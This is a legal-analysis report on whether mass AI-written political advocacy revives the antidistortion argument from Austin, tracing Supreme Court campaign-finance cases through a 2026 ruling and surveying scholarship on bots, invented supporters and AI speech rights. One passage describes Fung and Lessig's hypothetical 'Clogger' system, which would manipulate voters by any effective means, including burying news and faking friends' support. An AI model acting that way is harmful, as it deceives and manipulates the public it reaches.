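# Mass AI-generated political speech and the legal argument about distorted public support

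## Where the argument about distorted public support came from

In United States constitutional law, the antidistortion argument is the claim that government may limit political spending or speech whose volume bears little relation to public support for the ideas expressed. Six Supreme Court justices accepted the argument in *Austin v. Michigan State Chamber of Commerce* (1990), a dispute over one newspaper advertisement. Five justices rejected it in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010).

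AI systems have given people a reason to revisit the argument about distorted public support. A sponsor can now use AI to write thousands of differently worded political messages at almost no cost, and some such messages have gone out under the names of people who never wrote them. Officials and citizens judge how much support a position has partly from the messages they see, but this "apparent support" may have little to do with how many people hold the view. In this report, "mass AI-generated advocacy" means political messages that AI systems write in large numbers for a sponsor, whether or not real people agreed to send them. Whether government may act against such advocacy depends heavily on what the Supreme Court accepted in 1990 and which parts of that it later rejected.

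### Buckley and Bellotti

The argument's history starts with the Supreme Court's *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a challenge to the campaign finance law that Congress had tightened in 1974. Under that law, a person could give no more than $1,000 to a candidate per election and $25,000 to all candidates and committees in a year. A person or group could also spend no more than $1,000 a year on independent expenditures about an identified candidate, meaning advocacy paid for without consulting any campaign.

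The Supreme Court upheld the cap on gifts to candidates but struck down the cap on independent spending. It reasoned that reaching a mass audience costs money, so a cap on spending reduces the amount of speech, while a cap on gifts only marginally restricts the donor's freedom to communicate. The Court also saw a greater risk of corruption in gifts, because a large gift can buy a favour, but money spent without any arrangement with the candidate is unlikely to.

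Congress's defenders had also argued that the spending cap would even out the ability of different people and groups to affect elections. The justices answered that restricting some speakers to raise the relative voice of others was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". Defenders of limits on political spending have since had to answer or avoid that objection.

Two years later, in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), five Supreme Court justices struck down a Massachusetts law that barred businesses from spending money to influence a referendum unless the question materially affected them. The First National Bank of Boston and other companies had wanted to campaign against an amendment permitting a state income tax, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*. The Court held that the worth of speech to the public does not depend on whether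 it comes from a corporation or a person. In a line at the head of Princeton University's casebook extract from the decision, Justice Lewis Powell wrote that government may not limit the stock of information from which the public draws.

Powell's reasoning, however, relied on the fact that a referendum has no officeholder to bribe, which left open the question of campaigns for office. In a footnote quoted in a case summary by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces federal campaign law, he wrote that a right to speak on public issues "implies no comparable right" in those campaigns. Four justices dissented. Byron White wrote for himself, William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, according to Katz (2009) in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti (1978)*, and William Rehnquist dissented alone. All four were in the *Austin* majority twelve years later, and Marshall wrote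 its opinion.

### The tests that courts apply

American judges apply stricter standards to some speech laws than to others, and much of the argument over AI is about which standard to use.

Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that single out speech for its content, including a ban on corporate advertisements for or against a candidate. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws pass this test.

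Exacting scrutiny, despite its name, is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny. Courts apply it to political disclosure laws, which must be substantially related to an important government interest and narrowly tailored to it. The usual example is a rule requiring televised election advertisements to name their sponsors.

Intermediate scrutiny covers rules that apply whatever the speaker's message. Such a rule must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A city that limits how loud loudspeakers can be on residential streets at night, for campaign vans and ice-cream vans alike, would defend its rule under this test. A limit on the number of AI-written messages differs from a noise limit because the number of messages mostly affects what readers conclude, not whether they can sleep.

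Courts apply a separate test to caps on contributions to candidates, which need only be "closely drawn" to a sufficiently important interest. That test has become much stricter since 2014, as the latest case shows.

### What Austin held

The Michigan State Chamber of Commerce was funded by compulsory dues from more than 8,000 members, three-quarters of them for-profit companies. In 1985 Michigan scheduled a special election for a seat in its House of Representatives, and the Chamber wanted to buy a local newspaper advertisement supporting one of the candidates. State law made it a felony to pay for the advertisement from the Chamber's general treasury. The Chamber could lawfully have paid from a separate political fund, made up of voluntary donations from people connected with its members. It already had such a fund and expected it to hold over $140,000 for the 1986 elections. In practice,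 the constitutional question was which of the two accounts the Chamber could use.

Marshall applied strict scrutiny and held that the Michigan law passed. His reasoning packs together three claims that do not depend on each other.

One argument is about the privileges that state law gives corporations. Limited liability, perpetual life and favourable treatment of their assets help them accumulate capital. Marshall stressed that this state-conferred structure justified the limit on corporate spending, and that large wealth alone did not. On this reasoning, the state may limit spending by a small incorporated shop but not by a billionaire with unpopular opinions.

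Marshall also argued that corporate spending may not reflect public support, a point he took from a 1986 decision about a small anti-abortion group, *FEC v. Massachusetts Citizens for Life*. Investors give a company money because they want a return, and customers because they want a product. Neither group is endorsing a political programme. Corporate spending can therefore have "little or no correlation to the public's support for the corporation's political ideas", a phrase that later opinions disputed. This is why Michigan's separate fund mattered so much to the Supreme Court. People who give to a political fund know what the money is for, so the fund's spending reflects their support. The same reasoning explains why the state could leave unincorporated unions unrestricted. A union member who disliked the union's politics could decline to pay for them and keep the other benefits of membership,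 while a business that disliked the Chamber's politics would have had to leave the Chamber.

Marshall wrote that the law ensured that expenditures reflected "actual public support", but a separate fund reflects the support of its donors, who may be few and rich. It is a better gauge of public support than a treasury full of dues, but it does not measure opinion among the public as a whole.

The remaining claim is that companies use resources from the economic marketplace to get an unfair advantage in the political one. Marshall called the result "a different type of corruption", separate from the trading of money for favours. The label mattered because the justices had until then accepted only one reason for restricting campaign money, which was to prevent corruption or its appearance. When Marshall set out this interest, he cited no election whose result corporate spending had changed. The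 Chamber objected that the law also covered small firms without much money, and he answered that their potential for distortion was enough to justify covering them.

Marshall denied that the law equalised speakers, which *Buckley* forbade. His denial is partly convincing, because Michigan did not cap the Chamber's political fund or boost anyone else's speech. But calling an advantage unfair requires some idea of a fair share, and Marshall based his on a speaker's share of public support. A law that pushes spending towards that share still adjusts speakers' relative influence, even if it doesn't make them equal.

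The reasoning in *Austin* does not depend on voters misreading the advertisement. A reader of the local paper would have correctly understood that a business lobby was backing a candidate. Marshall objected that the lobby's spending was out of proportion to its public support. He did not claim that readers would mistake the advertisement for a sign of popular feeling. Objecting to AI-generated speech because it creates a false appearance of public support therefore extends *Austin* rather than simply applying it.

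### How Citizens United took it apart

For a while, the argument gained influence. In 2002 Congress barred corporations and unions from using treasury money for broadcast, cable or satellite advertisements that named a federal candidate shortly before an election. This ban was broader than Michigan's, but the Supreme Court relied on *Austin* to uphold it in *McConnell v. FEC* (2003). In 2007, as the Congressional Research Service explains, the Court narrowed the ban to advertisements that could reasonably be read only as an appeal to vote for or against a candidate.

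Citizens United was a nonprofit corporation with an annual budget of about $12 million, most of it from individual donors. In January 2008 it released a 90-minute film attacking Hillary Clinton, who was then seeking the Democratic presidential nomination. A cable company offered to carry the film on demand for $1.2 million, and the group sued because it feared prosecution. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, decided the case on the broadest available ground and overruled *Austin*, along with the part of *McConnell* that rested on it. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote a long dissent for himself and the other three justices.

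Kennedy held that a state cannot require corporations to give up free speech in exchange for limited liability. If it could, the government might ban a corporation from publishing a political book. The government's lawyer said that the FEC had never applied the law to a book, and that a publisher would have a good case if it did, but this did not reassure Kennedy. Stevens replied that corporations have no beliefs or consciences, and that a limit on spending from their treasuries does not stop any human being from speaking. He also asked who is speaking when a company endorses a candidate. He doubted that it was the customers, and said it was not the shareholders, who rarely hear about the endorsement in advance.

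In a few lines, Kennedy held it "irrelevant" that corporate funds may not match public support for the corporation's ideas. All speakers, he wrote, pay for their speech with money from the economic marketplace, and much of it comes from people who disagree with them. A novelist's royalties or an heir's dividends do not reflect public support for the recipient's political views either. If this mismatch justified limiting corporate speech, it would justify limiting nearly everyone's. The reply does not depend on the speaker being a corporation, so it also applies to the argument about chatbots.

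Stevens's best answer concerned listeners. When companies buy up the prime broadcasting slots before an election, he wrote, they can "flood the market with advocacy" that bears little relation to the ideas of real people, whose own opinions then get less of a hearing. He added that voters may conclude that big spenders run the country and stop taking part. He allowed that the majority would be right to believe there is no such thing as too much speech if people had unlimited free time to listen to all of it. Kennedy trusted the public to judge what it heard, so his remedy for a powerful faction was to let every faction speak. Neither offered much evidence about how audiences behave. Stevens's point about scarce attention has aged better than the one about broadcasting slots because it doesn't depend on corporations or television.

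Kennedy also argued that *Austin*'s reasoning would let Congress silence newspaper and television companies, since they too amass wealth with the help of the corporate form and publish views that few people share. He thought that by exempting them, Congress had come close to admitting the reasoning was bad. Stevens answered that the press has a special place in the First Amendment's text and history, and that in any case no media company was before the court. The second point is fair, but anyone who wants to restrict speech because it is out of proportion to its public support still has to explain why an unpopular newspaper may print a million copies.

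The law also fitted its purpose badly. It covered millions of businesses, most of them small, although its defenders talked of "immense aggregations of wealth". Yet 24 individuals had legally given $142 million to independent political groups in the 2004 election cycle. Stevens thought the law's effect on small firms mattered little, because their owners could still speak in their own names.

By then the government had nearly abandoned the antidistortion argument and was defending the ban as a way to prevent corruption and protect dissenting shareholders. Kennedy rejected the claim that independent spending corrupts, noting that the record in *McConnell*, more than 100,000 pages long, contained no direct example of votes exchanged for such spending. He rejected the shareholder argument because the ban applied only to some media in the weeks before an election, and because it covered even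 companies with a single owner. Stevens argued that distortion had always been a form of corruption, an improper influence on officeholders, and that the position of dissenting shareholders was further proof that corporate spending did not reflect real support.

Kennedy last considered how much weight to give precedent. He thought *Austin* had broken with *Buckley* and *Bellotti*, and that experience had shown speakers finding ways around such laws. He added that rapid changes in technology, such as blogs and social networking sites, were a reason not to restrict particular media or speakers. Anyone who now cites new technology as a reason to revive *Austin* has to address the majority's use of it as a reason to overrule the case.

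According to the FEC's summary, the decision left in place the ban on corporate contributions to candidates and upheld the disclosure rules that Citizens United had also challenged.

### Where the law stands after June 2026

The Supreme Court set the current law in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, decided six to three on June 30, 2026. Congress had limited what a political party may spend in consultation with its candidates. The national party's cap was at most $130,600 for a House candidate and about $32.4 million for a presidential candidate in 2024. The Court had upheld such caps in 2001, and Republican committees and JD Vance, then a Senate candidate, sued in 2022 to undo that ruling. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the federal government agreed with them, so the justices appointed an outside lawyer to defend the statute. Three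 Democratic committees joined in its defence.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh ruled out justifying the caps by a wish to reduce campaign spending, to level the playing field, or to raise or lower the relative influence of particular groups or views. "Congress may not dictate how much political speech is too much," he wrote. The only acceptable reason is to prevent quid pro quo corruption, meaning money in exchange for official acts, or its appearance. Influence over officials, access to them and their gratitude do not count as corruption. Rules that stop donors from evading the limits on gifts to candidates can serve that interest, but as the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) summarises the ruling, the existing gift limits, disclosure rules and rules on gifts that donors direct to a particular candidate already protect it.

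The majority never names *Austin* and did not need to, because the rejection of levelling comes directly from *Buckley*. Kavanaugh does invoke distortion, but as a reason to remove a restriction. He observed that political action committees, the outside groups that pool political money, raised over $15.7 billion in the 2024 cycle against $2.7 billion for the parties, and wrote that weakened parties "distort the political system". Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, mocked this as a seat-of-the-pants "equilibrium theory" and pointed out that the justices had themselves created the imbalance in *Citizens United* and other cases. She has a point about consistency, but it would be a stretch to read Kavanaugh's remark as permission to impose a restriction.

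In 2026 Kagan and the other two dissenters defended the caps solely as a guard against quid pro quo corruption, the ground that the majority had left standing, and her dissent did not ask the Court to restore *Austin*. She argued that a donor could write one cheque of $551,300 to a joint fundraising committee, and most of it could pass through state parties to the national party. The national party could then pay the candidate's bills, although the direct limit on gifts to that candidate was $7,000.

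Two other parts of the opinion bear on AI rules, and the first concerns proof. Most states let parties coordinate freely with their candidates, and Kavanaugh treated the lack of any resulting scandal as strong evidence that the danger was speculative. He wrote that conjecture does not justify suppressing political speech. A legislature that wants to restrict AI-written advocacy should expect the same demand for evidence.

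The second is disclosure. Quoting an earlier case, Kavanaugh described it as often a less restrictive alternative to "flat bans on certain types or quantities of speech", and said the internet has made it far more effective because anyone can look up who paid for what. Kagan replied that a list of donors does not reveal what they were promised. Her objection is a good one when the harm is a secret bargain, but it has less force when the public is misled about who is speaking, because the missing information is then the speaker's identity. Still, Kavanaugh said he did not rely on disclosure alone, and the kind of campaign reports he had in mind name donors and payments, so they would not show whether the people who signed ten thousand letters exist.

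The sentence about a single legitimate interest applies only to laws that restrict campaign finances. Nobody in the case asked whether government may forbid a lobbyist to forge a constituent's signature, and the answer does not follow from a ruling on party budgets.

### Three things AI can do for a campaign

The cases from *Buckley* to 2026 all concerned money. Before AI, money was a workable proxy for the volume of messages, because sending more of them required more printing, postage or airtime. Three different uses of AI, which people tend to treat as one, weaken that link.

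A campaign can use AI to write persuasive messages, such as a better speech or separate versions of a leaflet for farmers and nurses, and then put its own name on them. In Citizens United (2010), neither side treated skill at persuasion as a reason to restrict speech. Chief Justice John Roberts, in his concurrence, ridiculed the idea of limiting corporations out of fear of their special ability to persuade. Stevens called this a straw man because he had never proposed it.

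A campaign can also use AI to express one sponsor's position in thousands of differently worded letters or posts. Real supporters may have agreed to send every one of them. This use is the closest to the concern in *Austin* about correlation with public support, but limiting it would conflict directly with Kavanaugh's sentence about how much speech is too much. A spending cap would also do little to limit it, because the extra messages cost almost nothing.

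Finally, a campaign can use AI to invent the people who send the messages. An invented supporter is someone presented as the author or backer of a message who does not exist or never agreed to be presented that way. Astroturfing in general presents an organised and usually paid campaign as the spontaneous action of ordinary citizens, but the people involved may all be real and willing. None of the opinions from *Buckley* to 2026 involved a fabricated person. The justices came closest in *McConnell* and *Citizens United*, where they upheld disclosure rules, relying on evidence that groups had run election advertisements behind "dubious and misleading names".

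The uses often occur together, but they do not have to. A consultant with a telephone directory could forge constituents' letters long before language models existed, and a membership group can have AI write 5,000 different letters for 5,000 members who each approve their own. The difference is hard for recipients to see. A California air board received about 20,000 emails in one campaign, and its staff could not tell from the number alone how many residents had meant to write.

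## The case that AI-generated advocacy revives the distortion argument

Few scholars, if any, have argued in print that AI gives *Austin* a second life. Several have supplied parts of the argument while writing about something else, such as propaganda, bots or campaign disclosure. Put together, the parts make this case:

1. Officials and citizens treat the number of messages they see as a sign of how many people hold a view.
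2. The number was a rough but usable sign while every message cost somebody time or money.
3. A sponsor with an AI system can send any number of differently worded messages for almost nothing, so the number has no connection with how many people agree.
4. Government has a compelling interest in keeping the public and its officials from getting a false picture of what people want.
5. The *Citizens United* majority rejected the antidistortion argument for reasons that concerned companies, newspapers and laws aimed at particular speakers, and those reasons fit software poorly.
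6. Government may therefore limit how much AI-generated advocacy a sponsor sends.

The conclusion applies to campaigns with invented supporters and also to campaigns in which real people agreed to every letter. Because it is this broad, it revives *Austin* and is more than a complaint about fraud, but its breadth also causes most of its problems.

### Why numbers matter

The claim about numbers builds on *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* (2018) by Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor. Judges began to build modern free speech law in the 1920s, when few people could publish, so they assumed that speakers were rare and that government was the main threat to them. Wu argues that online, speakers are plentiful and listeners' attention is scarce, so anyone who wants to suppress a view can publish so much other material that hardly anyone finds it. Wu calls this flooding and treats it as a kind of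 censorship, because the audience misses the view even though nobody has punished the speaker. Flooding can also work by "distorting the sense of how much support any given view has", which is close to Marshall's concern in *Austin*.

Wu's main evidence is about drowning out. Researchers who studied China's paid commenters estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year, and found that most of them cheered for the country or changed the subject. Wu puts the number of commenters at up to two million. At two million, each would write only about 224 posts a year, and a language model could write them all instead. Wu's evidence for false crowds is the fake groups and events that Russian operatives set up during the 2016 US election, along with the work of the Oxford researcher Philip Howard, who argues that voters are strongly influenced by what they think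 their neighbours think. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) extends the point to language models, which let a single actor send messages that seem to come from a wide range of people.

The case is reasonable up to this point, but the claim that machine output has no connection with public support goes too far. If a membership group has AI draft 5,000 letters and 5,000 members each approve one, an official can still learn something from the total, because the members agreed to send the letters, whoever drafted them. China's commenters also show that cost was never a very good filter. A safer claim is that the money available for wages and postage used to limit how many messages a sponsor could produce, and that with AI the sponsor can produce as many as it likes.

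Wu wants prosecutors to pursue fraud, harassment and the impersonation of human beings, and judges to tolerate those prosecutions. He does not ask for a cap on the number of messages.

### An imaginary election machine and some real bots

In *Here's what it might look like if A.I. is deployed* (2023), Harvard political scientist Archon Fung and Harvard legal scholar Lawrence Lessig warned about a hypothetical system called Clogger, which a campaign could use to win an election by any means that worked. Clogger would write separate messages for each voter, learn by trial and error which ones changed votes, and carry on conversations with millions of people at once. It might send the other side's voters sports news to bury the political messages they were getting. It might also manipulate people's social media circles so that their friends seemed to support the campaign.

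Only the last of these tactics concerns apparent support. The others are persuasion or distraction, which are less closely related to *Austin*. Fung and Lessig object that the winner would owe the office to better software, so the result would no longer show which policies voters wanted. Marshall had a similar worry about company treasuries. But candidates have always been able to win with better advertisements, and the votes that Clogger won would be real votes. Anyone who thinks those votes are worse evidence of what people want needs an account of manipulation that distinguishes Clogger from a very good campaign consultant. Fung and Lessig point to the secrecy of the machine's methods and its indifference to truth, but this only partly distinguishes the two, because consultants have not always been candid either.

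They see no reason to extend the First Amendment automatically to what such machines produce, and suggest that election commissions could try to ban or severely regulate the machines. They also recommend privacy rules, since Clogger would need huge amounts of personal data. Their narrower, "constitutionally safer" proposal would stop bots from passing as people and require campaigns to label machine-written messages.

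Hasen (2020), in *Deep Fakes, Bots, and Siloed Justices*, discusses a real case from the 2017 Senate race in Alabama. Democratic activists ran a fake online campaign to outlaw alcohol, hoping to put moderate Republicans off their party's candidate, Roy Moore. Accounts with Cyrillic names also posted in support of Moore on Twitter. Richard Hasen, an election law scholar, attributes them to a liberal group that backed Moore's opponent, apparently without the opponent's knowledge. The accounts were meant to lose Moore votes by making it look as if Russian bots supported him. A law that assumed fake support always helps the side it praises would not fit this case. Some of the material in the wider operation was also true, or simply opinion, and misrepresented only who was posting it.

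Hasen proposes a disclosure law that does not rely on *Austin*. Anyone who spends more than a set threshold on social media to influence an election would have to report the amount and its ultimate source, even when bots deliver the message privately. The threshold would be low enough to cover the roughly $100,000 that Russia spent on Facebook advertisements in 2016, and payments to engineers and consultants would count toward it. He thinks precedent supports such a law because disclosure requirements do not prohibit speech, though he worries about the Supreme Court's direction.

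### Other uses of the word "distortion"

Yasmin Dawood draws the closest link between *Austin* and digital speech in *First Amendment Governance* (2025), but it concerns the power of social media companies. She discusses *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute over Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms remove or demote posts. The majority relied on *Buckley* and wrote that government may not decide the right balance of private expression. Justice Samuel Alito, in a separate opinion that Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch joined, was more sympathetic to the states. He described Florida's law as an attempt to stop platforms from "unfairly influencing elections or distorting public discourse".

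Dawood notes that this closely resembles the argument the conservative justices rejected in campaign finance cases. Alito and Thomas both voted to overrule *Austin*. Their sympathy for the argument in *Moody* suggests that a justice's view of distortion can depend on who is doing the distorting, which gives some hope to those who want to revive the argument. The support is thin, however, because Alito was writing about companies that control what other people can say and hear, and a sponsor with a chatbot doesn't control anyone else's speech. Dawood proposes modest measures, including disclosure, a narrow ban on false election speech and ways of managing deepfakes.

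Other recent work uses similar words for different problems. In *Distorting the Press*, Kitrosser (2024) defends an "anti-distortion principle" under which government may not attach conditions to subsidised speech that corrupt the kind of speech it funds. For example, a state that funds investigative journalism could not forbid stories that make the governor look bad. Kitrosser distinguishes her principle from the one in the campaign finance cases, and it restrains government where *Austin* gave it more power.

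Painter (2023), in *Deepfake 2024*, pairs *Citizens United* with AI, but he worries that undisclosed money will pay for fake recordings of real candidates. He expressly excludes AI images of people who do not exist, so he does not cover invented supporters. He proposes a public warning system. Barclay (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Elections*, writes about AI-driven distortions in the marketplace of ideas and recommends labels and more transparency from platforms.

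### Do Kennedy's reasons fit software?

Kennedy treated a corporation as an association of citizens, so restricting its speech meant restricting theirs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* (2026) argues that this reasoning does not apply to groups of autonomous AI agents. A corporation arguably passes on the views of its shareholders, directors and officers, but if a campaign worker gives agents a goal and they decide what to write and where to post it, no person has chosen the words.

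That argument works against anyone who claims free speech rights for the software itself, but it is much weaker against the sponsor. A printing press is not an association of citizens either, yet a limit on printing restricts the people who use presses. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects a language model's text as an amplified form of human speech, even if the model has no rights of its own. A sponsor who lets a model choose the wording still makes political choices by picking the cause, the audience and the number of letters.

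Kennedy's point about the press is a somewhat stronger objection to *Austin* than to a rule on AI. A limit on AI-written letters would not affect a newspaper that prints its own journalists' work. But newspapers can use AI for editorials and tailored versions of articles, so the law would need a press exemption of the kind Kennedy distrusted, and somebody would have to decide who counts as the press.

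The case for reviving the distortion argument is strongest against the objection to rules that single out speakers. A limit on machine-written messages could apply equally to an oil company, a trade union and a retired schoolteacher. But it would still single out a technology, and Kennedy cited rapid changes in technology as a reason against restricting particular media.

Kennedy's broadest reply, that all speakers use money from people who disagree with them, applies to all speakers, not just companies. Someone reviving the distortion argument can answer that Kennedy was discussing money. People don't take the price of a company's advertisement as a count of its supporters, but they do take 20,000 letters as something like one. Kennedy's reply doesn't address this difference, which is the best new point in the revived argument. But relying on it turns a complaint about disproportionate influence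 into a complaint about misleading people. If all 20,000 letters were clearly labeled as written by one company, much of the complaint would disappear even though the volume stayed the same.

### Who gains when text is cheap

*Austin* concerned wealth that companies had gathered with the help of state law. The obvious objection to applying its argument to AI is that if AI lets anyone produce advocacy that only a rich company could once afford, it narrows the gap between such companies and everyone else that worried Marshall.

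The writing is certainly cheap. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) gives the price of o1, a leading OpenAI model of the time, as $60 per million words of output and $15 per million words of input. Suppose a sponsor wants 20,000 letters of 300 words, about as many messages as the California air board received:

- The letters come to 6 million words, which cost $360.
- A 200-word instruction for each letter comes to 4 million words of input, which cost $60.
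- OpenAI actually charges by the token, a fragment of a word. At about four tokens to three words, the $420 total becomes $560.
- The company also charges for the hidden working that o1 does before it answers. A thousand tokens of working per letter would add $1,200.

The full bill is then $1,760, or about nine cents a letter. *The Generative Reasonable Person* adds that prices fall quickly, so a sponsor could probably pay less now. If a person needed 15 minutes to write each letter and earned $20 an hour, the same job would cost $100,000.

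Cheap text removes one advantage of wealth but leaves several others in place. The remaining costs depend on whether the sponsor has supporters. A tenants' union with 20,000 willing members already has their addresses, and the members can send the letters from their own email accounts. A company with no such members has to buy contact data and then recruit people or invent them. If it invents them, it also needs accounts that platforms will not close and a way past spam filters. It will probably hire a consultant, and if the consultant charges $50,000, the writing accounts for less than 4 per cent of the combined bill.

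A limit on AI-written letters could even restore the company's lost advantage, because the company could pay people $100,000 to write its letters and the tenants' union probably could not. Individuals would also lose help in dealing with government. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes language models as intermediaries that reduce the work of understanding official texts, finding the right procedure and writing to public bodies. That help matters most to people who find writing difficult. Paget (2024), in *(Synthetic) Stump Speech*, lists lower costs among the advantages of synthetic media for campaigns, and also notes the danger of manipulating voters.

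Supporters of reviving the argument can reply that *Austin* never made wealth alone the problem, since it let Michigan restrict small firms too. If every cause can send 20,000 letters, officials learn even less from the mail than they did when only rich causes could. This answers the objection, but the argument is then no longer about corporations with special privileges, and it would restrict anyone who uses a chatbot to express a political opinion. Kennedy's warning that *Austin*'s logic would reach nearly everyone therefore fits the proposal.

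The same arithmetic is a problem for Hasen's disclosure rule, because a spending threshold that covers a $100,000 operation would miss a volunteer working alone who spends $1,760 on sending letters.

### Can readers discount the numbers?

Once a senator's staff know that letters cost pennies to generate with AI, they can give letters less weight, and voters can learn to do the same with a busy comment section. If they do, apparent support no longer misleads anyone, and the government has no distortion to correct.

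Discounting works badly when staff cannot tell which letters are fake. Suppose they assume that half of all letters are fake and halve every total. A tenants' union with 10,000 real letters gets credit for 5,000, while a sponsor with 20,000 fabricated letters gets credit for 10,000. The sponsor can undo the discount by ordering another 20,000 letters, but the union has no such way to add real ones. Staff can defeat the sponsor only by ignoring the totals altogether, but then they also disregard how many real people wrote for the union.

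People can discount messages selectively only if they know something about the source. In 2010 the utility PG&E provided almost all of the $46 million behind a California ballot measure that would have benefited it. State law required every advertisement to carry the company's name, and the measure narrowly lost. Hasen uses the case to show that voters rely on knowing who is behind a message. One close vote cannot prove that the disclosure defeated the measure. But the recipient of a fabricated letter sees a false name, and so lacks the information that Californians had.

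*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) suggests that bodies that invite public comments adopt stronger checks than CAPTCHAs, but warns that the extra effort could keep real people from taking part. People may also come to distrust genuine material. Dawood cites an experiment in which deepfakes more often left viewers uncertain than deceived them, and lowered their trust in news on social media.

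The damage to genuine petitions is therefore a serious reply to the discounting objection, but its strength depends on how much attention officials paid to mass mailings before AI. If they already gave the totals little weight, AI has not done much damage. The tenants' union suffers because other letters are false, and it would suffer far less from an equal number of honest letters on the other side. It is therefore hard to use this harm to justify a remedy that limits both false and honest letters.

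### What a court would have to accept

A court would first have to agree that preventing a false impression of public support differs from equalising speakers, which *Buckley* forbids. The difference is real when a message misstates who supports it, but much harder to see when 20,000 people have each agreed to send a letter and the government objects only to how easily they did so. The court would also have to give more weight to how speech affects democracy. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* observes that *Citizens United* was based on the speaker's rights. Readers also have rights, and Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* that those rights protect text that an AI program composes.

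The distortion argument would need evidence that the volume of AI-written advocacy misleads people on a scale that matters. In his 2026 opinion, Kavanaugh refused to accept conjecture about corruption, and a judge who applied the same standard of proof here would hear conflicting accounts. *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that public debate has exaggerated AI's effect on elections and that the exaggeration could produce poor policy.

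To defend a cap on messages, the government would then have to show that milder rules would not work. The scholars it would cite mostly recommend other measures, which would weaken its case. Hasen wants disclosure, Barclay wants labels, and Wu wants prosecutions for fraud. Fung and Lessig are willing to consider a ban, but they too describe a rule against bots posing as people as safer.

Finally, the court would have to accept some standard for how many letters fairly represent a given level of support. If 3 per cent of a state's residents hold a view, nobody can say whether 500 letters or 50,000 would represent them fairly, because people who care about an issue have always written more than people who do not. A legislature could commission a poll to find out how many residents agree, but officials could then consult the poll directly and leave everyone free to write.

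## The case that AI-generated advocacy is protected speech, and the case that it is not

If a court first decided whether AI-written letters are protected speech, it would not need to decide how many are too many. Some scholars and campaigners hold that the First Amendment protects AI-generated advocacy in any quantity, which would rule out the distortion argument. Others, including Salib in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), hold that a machine's output is nobody's protected speech, so a state could restrict it for ordinary reasons without reviving *Austin*. Most writers on both sides were considering chatbots that answer questions, and their arguments change when a sponsor sends the answers to a senator.

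### The reader's right to receive it

*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the technology think tank TechFreedom, begins with the right to read, which does not depend on a text having a human author. In *Martin v. Struthers* (1943), an Ohio town had arrested a Jehovah's Witness for handing out leaflets door to door, and the Supreme Court held that the town could not decide for householders what they might receive. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a federal law that let the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. Barthold infers that Americans may also read machine-generated text and judge it for themselves.

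Ronald Collins and David Skover had already made a similar argument about robots. In *Speech In, Speech Out*, Grimmelmann quotes their view that what matters is whether the receiver experiences the robot's speech as meaningful and potentially useful. *Against Theory, now with bots! On the Persistent Fallacy of Intentionless Speech* traces this view to 1970s literary criticism and rejects it.

The right to receive information is a good argument against a law that stops people from consulting a chatbot, but a less complete one against a limit on mass advocacy. Lamont wanted his magazine, and the householders in Ohio could turn visitors away. A senator's staff do not ask for 20,000 letters and cannot easily decline them. The letters also contain few separate ideas. If a state allowed a sponsor 500 AI-written letters, most of the arguments in the other 19,500 would probably still reach the senator.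 The senator would lose mainly repetition, and the case for protecting repetition rests more on the speaker's freedom than on the reader's.

Opponents doubt that readers have a right to receive information when no human is speaking. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on AI swarms, the Supreme Court's cases on this right involved human speakers, and one court refused to recognise a right to hear captive rhesus macaques, even if the monkeys were willing to communicate. The essay also cites *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), which requires people who sue as listeners to identify specific speakers and specific suppressed content. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that a language model has no intention to communicate, so its output is not speech and its users have at most a weak right to receive it.

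### Whose expression it might be

A sponsor can also claim the letters as its own speech. Salib quotes the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein as calling AI "the person's instrument". On this view, a law against writing pamphlets with AI restricts the pamphleteer, even if software chose the words. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo made a similar argument in 2019 about simpler bots, such as a program that endlessly reposts one political slogan. They added that more distance between the person and the bot's output should not reduce the protection. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, who also rely on readers' rights, suggest that in many common cases the output is the speech of the AI's creator.

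Barthold develops the creator's claim by comparing AI companies to editors. A company chooses what data to train its model on and what the model will not produce, much as a newspaper chooses what to print. In early 2024, Google's image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google for the opinions they saw in the pictures, and Google changed the system.

In a letter-writing campaign, the sponsor has a stronger claim to free-speech protection than the developer. The developer did not choose the cause, and its model would probably produce letters for the other side just as easily. A limit on what sponsors send would also leave the developer free to train and filter its models as it likes.

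In 2016, Toni Massaro and Helen Norton raised the more radical possibility that nothing in existing law rules out free speech rights for a sufficiently complex AI itself. They reasoned that such a system could contribute to democratic culture and the search for truth. Salib answers that foreigners, such as Belgians, also do both, yet the Supreme Court has held that they have no First Amendment rights when they are outside the United States. A federal appeals court has also declined to recognize free speech rights for a cat that was said to talk. In a later article with Margot Kaminski, Massaro and Norton observed that free speech theory has historically presumed a human speaker.

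### Moody and the balance of debate

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the case about the Florida and Texas social media laws, is more about what government may try to achieve than about who is speaking. The states thought the companies were tilting public debate. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treated selecting and arranging other people's posts as expressive activity, and applied *Buckley*'s rule that government may not rebalance speech.

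A cap on AI-written letters would have a similar purpose, but it would restrict a sponsor instead of a platform. If the legislature said it wanted ordinary constituents to make up a larger share of a senator's mail, it would be stating a purpose that *Moody* rules out. Kagan, who wrote *Moody*, also wrote the 2026 dissent defending limits on party spending, so some supporters of campaign finance law also object to rebalancing debate.

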